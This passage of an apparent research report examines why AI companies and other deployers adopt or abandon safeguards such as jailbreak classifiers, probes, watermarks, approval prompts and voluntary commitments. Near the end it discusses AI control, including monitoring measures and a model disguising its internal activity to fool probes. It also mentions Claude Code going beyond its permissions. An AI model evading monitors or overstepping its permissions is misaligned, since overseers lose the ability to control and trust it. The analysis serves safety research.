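Deployers may also be more likely to keep a safeguard that uses less compute. In 2025, Anthropic said it might remove the extra protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. A deployer has less reason to remove a safeguard that adds 1 percent to compute than one that adds 24 percent.

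### Google and OpenAI

Google has adopted a similar method for a different danger. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The Google DeepMind researchers report that their findings informed the use of such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They chose probes partly because using a second model of similar ability instead could double the cost of every conversation.

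The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that does the same job. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 percent or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model, the combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors. The margins of error are wide, so the accuracy gain is less certain than the saving.

When the researchers set the thresholds, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and they almost never wanted to block an ordinary user. They gave much less weight to wrongly flagging a legitimate security question. Such questions look a lot like attacks, and the probe the researchers selected flagged about 7 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for Flash.

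The probe missed 42 percent of the prompts that another model had written to disguise an attack, while Flash missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Google's experience therefore supports the claim that cheap probes are practical at scale, but it doesn't show that they are as strong as Anthropic's full system.

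OpenAI, meanwhile, has been willing to devote a large share of its computing to safety. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning by Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, took up as much as 16 percent of total computing in some recent launches. A 16 percent share adds 19 percent to the computing used for everything else, which is close to the 23.7 percent for Constitutional Classifiers. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's figure is a maximum and its checks also cover images, video and topics such as self-harm.

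OpenAI tends to spend the most on safeguards just after a launch, when its policies are strictest, and relaxes those policies as it learns where the risks are. It also uses a cascade for biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner examines only that content.

The free gpt-oss-safeguard models give outsiders the compute-intensive half of this arrangement. OpenAI warns that the models take so much time and compute that screening everything on a platform is difficult, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate. A deployer with heavy traffic would therefore have to add its own first check that is faster and uses less compute.

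Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published policies on dangerous capabilities before they took these steps, so none of them is a good example of a reluctant deployer. These willing developers found similar ways to save money, and two of them paid for expensive screening when they thought the risk justified it.

### More refusals as the scope grew

The filter with the 0.05 percent refusal rate has a narrow target. Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted.

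The biology classifiers for Fable 5 covered far more legitimate science than the weapons filter had. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had expected many false positives and knew they would frustrate biologists, but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. To soften the effect, it sent blocked requests to a less capable model, so a biologist with a harmless question about a virus could still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

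A probe makes it affordable to check every message, but somebody still has to decide which biology questions are acceptable, and many honest ones are close to the line. Chemistry users had the same difficulty with the 2025 version. Anthropic again seems to be starting strict and refining later. It reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

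## Voluntary promises by AI companies: which were kept

Anthropic installed its jailbreak classifiers under a policy it had written for itself. AI companies have also promised safety measures to governments, usually with no penalty for breaking those promises. Here the reluctant deployer is the AI company. It decides whether to keep its promises, but much of the harm from a failure would fall on outsiders.

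A company gets much of the good publicity from a promise on the day it signs, but it bears the cost only if it keeps the promise. If nobody can check whether it does, keeping the promise adds little to *b*, the value to the company.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, to report publicly on what their models can and can't do, to research risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended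 the promises to hold until regulations covered the same issues. The White House set up no way to monitor progress.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the promises caused much of the disagreement.

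The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Money alone can't explain the gap, since Apple could have afforded any of these measures. However, Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

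| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The highest average, for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got full scores by default. Among the eight that did make them, the average was about 84 percent, still the highest for any promise. The lowest average, for model weights, is 17 percent in the paper's abstract instead of 23, because Palantir gets a full score in the detailed table but zero in the text.

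The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69 percent, and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already matched the promises more closely. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the results don't show how much the promises changed the companies' behavior.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

Wang and colleagues didn't estimate what each promise cost to keep. But some promises combine easy and hard steps, and the number of companies that took each step is informative:

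- Sharing information: all 16 companies had joined a forum, simply by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Seven belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to share non-public information with the government, by letting the institute test their models.
- Red-teaming: seven companies showed that they did it internally and eight that they used outsiders, but only two covered all the dangers listed in the promise.
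- Public reporting: all 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations.

In each case, more companies took the easier step, but they also skipped some cheap ones. Helping citizens understand AI would cost a large firm very little, yet no company earned the point for it, perhaps partly because the promise was vaguely worded. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, though the prizes Anthropic paid its classifier testers suggest that such rewards are affordable too.

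Whether a company keeps a promise seems to depend on what it gains as well as how hard the promise is to keep. Describing a model's abilities also advertises it, while a reward programme brings in reports of problems. The scores therefore fit the first section's condition, *b* > *c*, better than the simpler idea that companies keep easy promises. However, this interpretation was made after the scores were known, when it is easy to find a pattern. A fairer test would be to have people who hadn't seen the scores rate *b* and *c* for each step, then compare their ratings with the scores.

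### Telling inaction from silence

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have done nothing, or it may have acted and not said so. If every published claim is true, then

average score = share of companies that kept the promise × share of those that published proof

A score of 17 percent could mean that 17 percent of companies protected their model weights properly and all of them published proof, or that every company did and about one in six published proof. Security teams have good reason not to describe their defences, so the score is weak evidence of how well companies guard their weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security questions, so some disclosure must be possible.

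Companies are much less likely to have undisclosed reward programmes, because a company that wants strangers to report flaws has to tell them that it pays. Salesforce, for example, had a reward programme but didn't specify that it covered AI systems, so it got no point. A researcher who found a flaw in a Salesforce chatbot wouldn't know whether the programme covered it either. Scoring companies on what they disclose can therefore detect inaction when a measure works only if people know about it.

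The scores can also be too generous, because they rely on companies' own statements. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 *MIT Technology Review* article, for which the magazine asked the first seven signers what they had done. The article reported more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing, but it also relied largely on the companies' own answers.

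### How to mark an AI-generated image

Anyone can test the promise to mark images by generating one and looking for the mark.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to an image that people can't see but a program can detect. A simple version hides information in the brightness of individual pixels, for example by using a brightness of 200 for a 0 and 201 for a 1. Sturdier versions alter broader patterns in the image or place the watermark in the random noise from which many generators build a picture.

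A provenance label is text stored in the image file alongside the pixels, stating which tool made the image. Anyone can edit an ordinary label. The industry standard C2PA adds a cryptographic signature, which exposes tampering but doesn't stop anyone from deleting the label. Social networks often strip these labels automatically when people share images.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, whose journal version is called *Missing the Mark*. They asked each generator for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the documentation, any available code and the images themselves for marks.

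| Kind of generator | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini | 10 | 8 |
| Apps that rent another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that don't disclose whose model they use | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Five of those 19 marked only some of their images, so 14 generators, or 28 percent, marked images consistently. Another six of the 19 relied entirely on ordinary labels, which are easy to remove. The researchers may have missed some watermarks, because not every company releases a detector. Meta, for instance, says it uses an invisible watermark but doesn't share the program needed to detect it.

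Visible labels were rarer. Nine generators added one, but five of those let users remove it, so only four (8 percent) always label deepfakes visibly. Rijsbosch and colleagues think companies avoid visible labels because of their effect on the product, not because of cost or technical difficulty. Some small apps label free images and drop the label for paying customers, which makes it a nuisance that people will pay to avoid.

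Five of the tested products came from companies that had signed the 2023 promises: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. All five marked their images, but the companies had promised "robust" marks, and C2PA labels may not meet that standard.

The companies that kept their promise to mark AI images may have done so for other reasons. Of the ten generators that used their company's own model, six came from companies that had never signed, and four of those six also marked their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies have their own reasons to mark images. Many run social networks or search engines that AI images could clutter, and models get worse when companies train them on AI-generated material.

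Watermarks often disappeared when someone other than the developer ran the model. DreamStudio marked its images, but two of Stability AI's models produced unmarked ones when the researchers ran them on Hugging Face. Most watermarks are added after the model generates an image, so anyone building on the model can skip that step, much as business customers can leave content filters off. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend building the watermark into the model, so that images would carry it unless app makers removed it.

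Computing requirements are unlikely to be the main obstacle to marking AI-generated content, at least for text. A study for the European Commission (2026) found that marking text takes little computing compared with generating it and doesn't significantly lower its quality.

### From promise to legal duty in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer a generative AI system under their own name to mark its images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them as artificial. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

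According to Resemble AI, a company that sells AI voice tools, the marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so *b*, which had been a little goodwill, now includes avoiding a large fine.

Free and open-source systems aren't exempt, but a developer that releases a model without an app has no marking duty under the article. The duty therefore falls partly on the small app makers that Rijsbosch and colleagues found least likely to mark images. Most of them are outside the EU, which will make enforcement harder.

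The 2023 promises covered watermarks only for audio and images, but the EU AI Act already seems to have extended the practice to text. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text to meet its obligations under Article 50 of the Act. The watermark may also help Anthropic comply with a very similar Californian law that took effect on 2 August. A developer, Guillaume Meyer, dislikes Anthropic's method, so he has already released a tool that he says removes the watermark.

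Nobody has yet published a comparable count of image generators since the duty took full effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues made their detection software public, so anyone could repeat the test on the same 50 products. Running the test from inside and outside the EU would help separate the effect of the law from a general rise in marking, unless companies mark images everywhere.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

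On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

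Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The Accord originally had no deadlines either, but in December the companies agreed to five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. They differ in how much an outsider can check:

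| Deadline | What each company will do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one, but not whether it has any power |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
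| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying | Whether the company reports a meeting |

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future promises be precise, suited to each company's role and open to public verification. The Accord's deadlines make it more precise than the 2023 promises. But Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, has the same list of duties as OpenAI.

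Auditors could greatly improve verification because they can examine evidence that a company won't publish, such as how it protects its model weights, and so tell whether a company that reports nothing has also done nothing. However, Stan points out that they have no date by which to finish their work, and none of the five deadlines concerns publishing their findings. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and leave the public no better informed.

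### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The text was still open to new signatures. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are on neither list, so only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on both the Paris Call and the Accord.

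Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signers agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

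The repository is the easiest promise to check, because it will either appear or not. The shutdown mechanisms are probably the most valuable and the hardest to verify, since outsiders can't see whether a company could stop a training run or how quickly. The Paris Call sets no deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA says it has no strong means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

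### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

One argument for voluntary promises is that they let companies try out safety measures before lawmakers make them compulsory. The Accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the Accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it a start, but he did not say that a law should follow.

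The history of image marking gives this view some support. By the time the EU's duty applied, large companies already had a common standard and working detectors, which should make the law easier to obey and enforce. But the EU had begun drafting the AI Act two years before the 2023 promises, so the promises can't have prompted it. Their wording wasn't much of a model for legislation either, since Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria to judge whether companies had kept them.

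Critics fear that voluntary promises reduce the pressure to pass a law. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that the only way to reduce the harm is "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers, which harms the public. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. On the day of the signing, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised that the government wouldn't restrict AI development. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

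In US federal policy, events so far fit the critics' view better. The 2023 promises were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, but three years later the White House obtained another set of promises. This doesn't prove the promises held back a law, because Congress was deadlocked anyway. The companies' response to a bill making the Accord's audits compulsory would be better evidence. If they supported the bill, the Accord would look like preparation for law. Pascal's suspicion would be much harder to dismiss if they cited the Accord as a reason to reject it.

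## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases, somebody could leave the protection off, at least for a time. The uptake figures in the table comparing the cases count different things (users, page loads, files, companies), so a higher number in one row doesn't mean that protection was more successful.

| Case | Who paid | Who was protected | Default | Main friction | Uptake | Retention | Evidence |
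|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor sign-in | Customer organisations | Mostly themselves | Off; on for new customers from October 2019 | Old software that can't use it | About 9% of users in 2020, slightly over half of accounts in 2022 | About 1% opted out in the first eleven weeks | Microsoft's own data |
| Web encryption | Site operators, then hosts and a nonprofit | Mostly visitors | Off; many hosts later turned it on | Price and manual work | 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015, about 95–99% by 2020 | No figure, but renewal is often automatic | Browser statistics over time |
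| Safer model files | Publishers and library maintainers | People who open the files | Safetensors standard from 2023; PyTorch's restricted loader on from 2025 | Checking conversions; models that won't load | 13.9% of conversion proposals accepted | 98.7% of converted repositories kept the old file | Researchers' counts of public files |
| Content filters | Businesses that build on a model | Their users and outsiders | Off for newer Gemini models, on at Azure | Setup, delay, false positives | Unknown | Unknown | Company documents, code, interviews |
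| Approval prompts | Developers, in attention | Mostly themselves | On, until auto mode began replacing them in August 2026 | Constant interruption | Nearly everyone at first | 49.5% had standing permissions; a quarter of sessions bypassed all checks | Anthropic's own data, independent surveys |
| Jailbreak classifiers | Anthropic | Mostly strangers | On for the models they cover | Computing cost, refusals | One developer, with similar methods at two others | Still in use in 2026, with a wider scope | Anthropic's own tests |
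| Voluntary promises | AI companies | Mostly outsiders | None | Varies by promise | Average score of 53% | Not measured | Researchers' scoring of public documents |

Four explanations might account for the differences: defaults, cost, the deployer's own benefit, and control of a shared platform.

### Defaults

Defaults explain the behaviour of inattentive deployers well. Years of marketing did little to increase the use of multi-factor sign-in, but when Microsoft turned it on by default for new customers, hardly any of them turned it off in the first weeks.

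The safetensors conversion tool also fits this explanation, although it looks like a failure of persuasion. Model owners refused only about 2.6 percent of the proposals that Casey and colleagues collected, and didn't answer most of them. If Hugging Face had treated silence as consent, most of those models would probably have a safe copy by now, but some owners who ignored a proposal would have objected to an automatic change.

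PyTorch's restricted loader is the worst fit. It was on by default, and the maintainers of flair turned it off because their models wouldn't load. The new default also came with PyTorch's own advice to turn it off when loading a complete saved model instead of just the weights, which is reasonable because the file won't open otherwise.

All the rejections that Kellas and colleagues found involved just 36 functions. Adding those functions to the approved list might have prevented much of the breakage, if they are safe to allow.

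A default seems to last until someone has a reason to notice it. Once it breaks something, a deployer who had never thought about the setting looks for a way to turn it off.

### Cost

Let's Encrypt is the best evidence that cost matters. ISRG (2019), the nonprofit that runs it, calls the service pivotal to the growth in encrypted page loads between 2015 and 2019.

Let's Encrypt probably played a smaller role among popular sites. Aas and colleagues looked at about 94,000 sites that had stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019 and were using Let's Encrypt at the end of that period. Of these, 75 percent had previously used HTTPS with a certificate from another authority, so Let's Encrypt gave them a cheaper or easier way to get something they already had. Among all sites that adopted Let's Encrypt, however, most were new to HTTPS.

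The jailbreak classifiers fit less neatly than they first appear to, because Anthropic was already using them before their cost fell.

This explanation fits Safetensors least well. Owners had to do little more than check a conversion before accepting it, and that small effort can hardly explain why five in six proposals went unanswered.

Similarly, a website that already has HTTPS can send browsers one extra line that stops them from connecting without encryption. This costs nothing, but HTTP Archive's *Security*, part of a yearly survey of millions of websites, found the line on only 36 percent of pages visited on mobile.

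Lowering *c*, the cost to the deployer, can change the outcome only if the deployer is considering whether to adopt the mechanism. It helped small website owners who wanted encryption but couldn't justify the price. It did much less for model owners who may never have read the proposal.

### The deployer's own benefit

The record of the voluntary promises fits this explanation fairly well. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that every company except Apple had listed uses of its models that it considers inappropriate. Such a list probably also protects the company, which can point to it when a customer misuses the model.

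In another example, the second factor on Microsoft's consumer accounts also helps people who have forgotten their password. Weinert reports that the share of password recoveries completed without help rose from less than 20 percent in 2014 to more than 90 percent in 2019. This benefit may help explain why so few users left, but not why they registered, since Microsoft required them to.

Sign-in security for organisations fits worst, because few organisations used it before the default changed, even though it probably offers the clearest private benefit in the table. In 2022, Weinert wrote that many organisations didn't know about these security features or the attacks they prevent. Deployers apparently act on the benefits they notice, and the benefit of preventing a future break-in is easy to overlook.

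The jailbreak classifiers are an awkward case for the opposite reason, because Anthropic paid for a protection that mainly benefits third parties. A company without a published safety policy like Anthropic's might well have chosen not to pay for it.

### Control of a shared platform

Some protections spread because one organisation could decide for many others. Certificate Transparency reached nearly every new public certificate after browser makers began rejecting certificates without log receipts. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* finds a similar pattern in ten years of daily visits to the million most popular websites. Protections that an infrastructure provider can switch on for its customers improved steadily, while those that needed someone to return and finish the configuration did not. Report URI sells security monitoring to website owners, so it has a commercial interest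 in the second half of that finding.

By a rough estimate, hosting companies account for at least a third of Let's Encrypt's reach, and probably a good deal more, but many individual operators also adopted it themselves. According to Aas and colleagues, the largest providers that automatically give every customer a certificate accounted for 34 percent of the names on Let's Encrypt certificates, and a single company, Unified Layer, for 27 percent. About half of all domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies often install for their customers. Many of the remaining names were on cloud services such as Amazon's, where customers decide for themselves.

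Google's content filters fit this explanation worst. Google controls the service through which developers use Gemini, but it turned most of the filters off by default. Controlling a platform doesn't give its owner a reason to protect outsiders. The owner may be a reluctant deployer too, with customers who complain about blocked messages and rivals who block fewer of them.

None of the four explanations fits every row, but they can be combined. Control of a platform determines who gets to choose. A default then reaches the deployers who aren't paying attention, and friction strongly affects how many of them later opt out. The private benefit that matters most may be the platform owner's, because the owner decides whether to use its control. Seven cases are limited evidence for this account, but it explains why Microsoft's default lasted better than PyTorch's. Microsoft could see which customers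 would have trouble and postpone the change for them, while PyTorch's maintainers released it to everyone who upgraded.

### Adopting a protection and keeping it intact

A deployer can adopt a mechanism and still lose most of its protection, as approval prompts show most clearly. Nearly all Claude Code users would have counted as adopters on their first day, but about half of the command-line users later gave the agent standing permission for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. That figure includes people who did so only once, so it overstates how many had given up on the prompts.

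Model files lose protection differently. Nearly all the repositories that added a safetensors file also kept the old pickle file, and a count of safetensors adoption would include them all, even where people's software still opens the pickle file. A standing permission mostly endangers the developer who wrote it, whereas the owner of an old pickle file may never learn that someone opened it.

Websites provide a third example, on a much larger scale. A Content Security Policy is a list of rules that a site sends to the browser, often including which scripts may run on the page. If an attacker inserts a script, the browser should refuse to run it. HTTP Archive found such policies on 21.9 percent of sites, up from 18.5 percent a year earlier. But 92 percent of the policies with script rules contained "unsafe-inline", a setting that allows scripts written directly into the page, as attackers'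 scripts often are.

Report URI's figure is lower, at 46.8 percent, largely because it counts all policies, including the many without script rules. Browsers ignore the setting in some cases, such as when a site marks its own scripts with one-time codes. About 20 percent of policies with script rules use such codes, and even if all of those are sound, roughly seven in ten policies with script rules still have the security hole.

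Site owners presumably add "unsafe-inline" because their own pages contain inline scripts that would otherwise stop working. Developers who allow every Python program have a similar reason. In both cases the mechanism stays on, but the exception disables the part that caused trouble, which also provided much of the protection. A survey that records only whether a company has a guardrail would miss such exceptions.

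### What the cases cannot show

These cases are unusual because they left a public record. Protections that nobody adopted mostly left none, so the comparison leaves out why they failed. Uptake is also easiest to count where a single company runs the service and can see every account, so cases with good records are likely to be ones where a platform had control. This may make defaults and platforms look more important than they are. Content filters on models that businesses run on their own machines are probably closer to the typical case, and nobody has an uptake figure for them.

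None of the seven cases includes a randomised test of uptake. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured the mechanism's strength, not its uptake. In most of the other cases, several things changed at once. Let's Encrypt removed both the price and the manual work, and Microsoft's security defaults were both simpler than its earlier controls and turned on automatically. With four explanations and only seven cases, it is easy to fit an explanation to each case afterwards.

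Public key pinning shows that low adoption can have several causes. Palmer cites an August 2016 count that found it on 375 of the million most popular sites. The danger of locking out visitors is one explanation. Palmer also notes that Edge and Safari didn't support pinning, so a site that took the risk protected only some of its visitors, and that operators had trouble working out which keys were safe to pin. One participant in the discussion of the plan objected that such a technology needs 10 or 15 years to catch on, and that Google was giving up after a couple. Nobody can now find out whether pinning would have spread with more time.

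Much of the data comes from companies that were promoting the product it describes. Microsoft published its opt-out count in the post that introduced security defaults, and Anthropic published its approval rates when it replaced the prompts. These numbers may well be accurate, but the companies chose which ones to release. The figures can also measure something narrower than adoption. Cunningham and colleagues measured the final classifier's 0.05 percent refusal rate in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a filter scores real conversations without affecting them. The rate is an estimate of how often users would be refused and doesn't measure how they would react.

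None of the seven cases involves an AI system that resists the mechanism, which is the most important gap for alignment research. The adversaries were people: password thieves, certificate forgers, writers of malicious files and jailbreakers. Claude Code sometimes went too far, but in the incidents Anthropic describes it was trying to finish a task. A system that wanted a safeguard removed could look for ways around it, or behave well until its deployer decided the safeguard was a waste of money.

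This affects the evidence on how strong the safeguards are more than the evidence on whether deployers will adopt them. Anthropic argues that its probes are hard to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's answers more easily than its internal activity. The tests behind that argument used human attackers, so they don't show whether a model could disguise its own activity. But deployers will presumably dislike delay, broken features and false alarms just as much when the safeguard is meant to contain the model itself.

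## Choosing between a stronger mitigation and one that more deployers will use

Researchers often have to choose between a stronger mitigation and one that is more convenient for deployers. A second classifier catches more attacks but adds delay, and a stricter file loader stops more malicious models but rejects more harmless ones. A simple model shows when each choice prevents more harm.

A deployer adopts a mechanism if

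*b* + *p* > *c*

Here *b* is what the protection is worth to the deployer, *c* is the friction, and *p* is outside pressure, such as fines, lost contracts or staff who threaten to leave. Across all deployers,

harm prevented = Σ (share of expected harm × uptake × retention × strength)

The sum has one term for each deployer. Expected harm is a possible harm's size times its probability. A deployer's uptake is the share of its use that the mechanism covers, and its retention is how much of that coverage it keeps intact.

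Suppose a strong mitigation prevents 90 percent of harm where it runs, but only 10 percent of deployers adopt it. A light one prevents 40 percent, and 80 percent adopt it. If every deployer accounts for the same share of the harm and all adopters keep the mechanism on, the strong one prevents 0.10 × 0.90 = 9 percent of the total and the light one prevents 0.80 × 0.40 = 32 percent. If the strong one kept all its adopters, the light one would prevent less harm only if fewer than about 28 percent of its own adopters kept it on.

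Now suppose the few deployers willing to adopt the strong mitigation account for half of all harm. The strong mitigation then prevents 0.50 × 0.90 = 45 percent of all harm. If those deployers would also adopt the light mitigation, it covers about 89 percent of the harm and prevents 36 percent, so the ranking reverses.

| | Strong mitigation | Light mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm spread evenly | 9% | 32% |
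| Strong mitigation's adopters account for half the harm | 45% | 36% |

With these strengths, the strong mitigation prevents more harm once its adopters account for more than about 38 percent of the harm. Researchers rarely know that share, but they can often guess whether the harm is spread over many deployers or concentrated in a few. Almost any model can write a scam message, so the harm from scams is probably spread over thousands of deployers. Only the most capable models are likely to be much help with a biological weapon, so a few companies probably account for most of that risk.

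### When one failure anywhere is a catastrophe

Preventing half of all scams does about half as much good as preventing all of them. But if one misused model helped somebody release a deadly virus, every other company's precautions would hardly matter.

Suppose each of twenty deployers has a 5 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The chance that all twenty avoid it is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance of at least one failure is 64 percent. The strong mitigation cuts an adopter's risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the light one cuts it to 2.5 percent.

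| Who adopts what | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts anything | 64% |
| Two adopt the strong mitigation | 61% |
| Sixteen adopt the light one | 46% |
| All twenty adopt the light one | 40% |
| Sixteen adopt the strong one | 25% |
| All twenty adopt the strong one | 10% |

The light mitigation reduces risk more than the strong one if sixteen deployers adopt the light one and only two adopt the strong one. Nine adopters of the strong one would match those sixteen. But even if all twenty deployers used the light mitigation, the chance of catastrophe would be 40 percent. If sixteen deployers became perfectly safe, the four holdouts would still leave a 19 percent chance. Lowering the chance to 10 percent requires every deployer to adopt the strong mitigation, which is unlikely if adoption is voluntary.

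Failures may not be independent, because a jailbreak that beats a filter at one company may beat the same filter everywhere. If the light mitigation had an even chance of working perfectly at all sixteen adopters or failing at all of them, the 46 percent would improve slightly to 41 percent, but several companies would be more likely to fail at the same time.

### Users who move to unprotected providers

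If a filter blocks someone's request, they can try another provider. Gleave, who heads the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, warned in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) that bad actors will gravitate to the most vulnerable model, so for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model".

If people successfully repeat a share *m* of the blocked attempts elsewhere, the harm prevented is multiplied by 1 − *m*. Suppose the strong mitigation would otherwise prevent 45 percent of harm and the light one 36 percent. Suppose also that *m* is 0.5 with the strong mitigation, which leaves nine in ten providers unprotected, and 0.2 with the light one, which leaves two in ten unprotected. The strong mitigation then prevents about 23 percent of harm and the light one about 29 percent, so the ranking reverses again. These values of *m* are invented, and a determined attacker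 may need only one unprotected provider. If every attacker finds one, no harm is prevented until every provider adopts a protection.

Honest customers may also leave if false positives annoy them. If the two careful companies in the catastrophe example lost all their customers to the other eighteen, and the risk at those eighteen grew in proportion, the chance of a failure would return to 64 percent.

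*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* applies similar reasoning to the development of AI. It argues that without government enforcement, only cautious companies will add costly safeguards, and that these will slow them down while reckless companies advance. It acknowledges that the leading companies' models are still similar in capability despite the companies' differences on safety, but predicts that this won't last. The argument is strongest for expensive safeguards. A safeguard that adds 1 percent to computing costs, as Anthropic's latest classifiers do, shouldn't slow a company much.

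### Measures that a few employees could install

In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a case for light measures in *Ten people on the inside*. He imagines an AI company in a great hurry whose leaders don't take seriously the danger that their systems might pursue goals of their own. Ten employees do take it seriously but have little influence, so they can install only measures that would be less trouble for the company than firing them.

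Their measures have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 percent of the company's computing power. The measures must also require almost no work from colleagues, because the company will remove anything that makes somebody else's work harder. The team can still run something complicated if nobody outside the team has to deal with the complexity. In the model's terms, the company's leaders see little *b*, the ten employees supply a small *p*, and *c* has to be smaller still.

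People with experience of AI companies doubted that such measures exist. Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that "there are approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. Even asking another team for information takes up its time. Shah allowed one likely exception, software that reviews the actions of the company's internal AI systems afterward, so nobody has to wait for approval. The company might accept this more readily if the reviews also gave it information it wanted.

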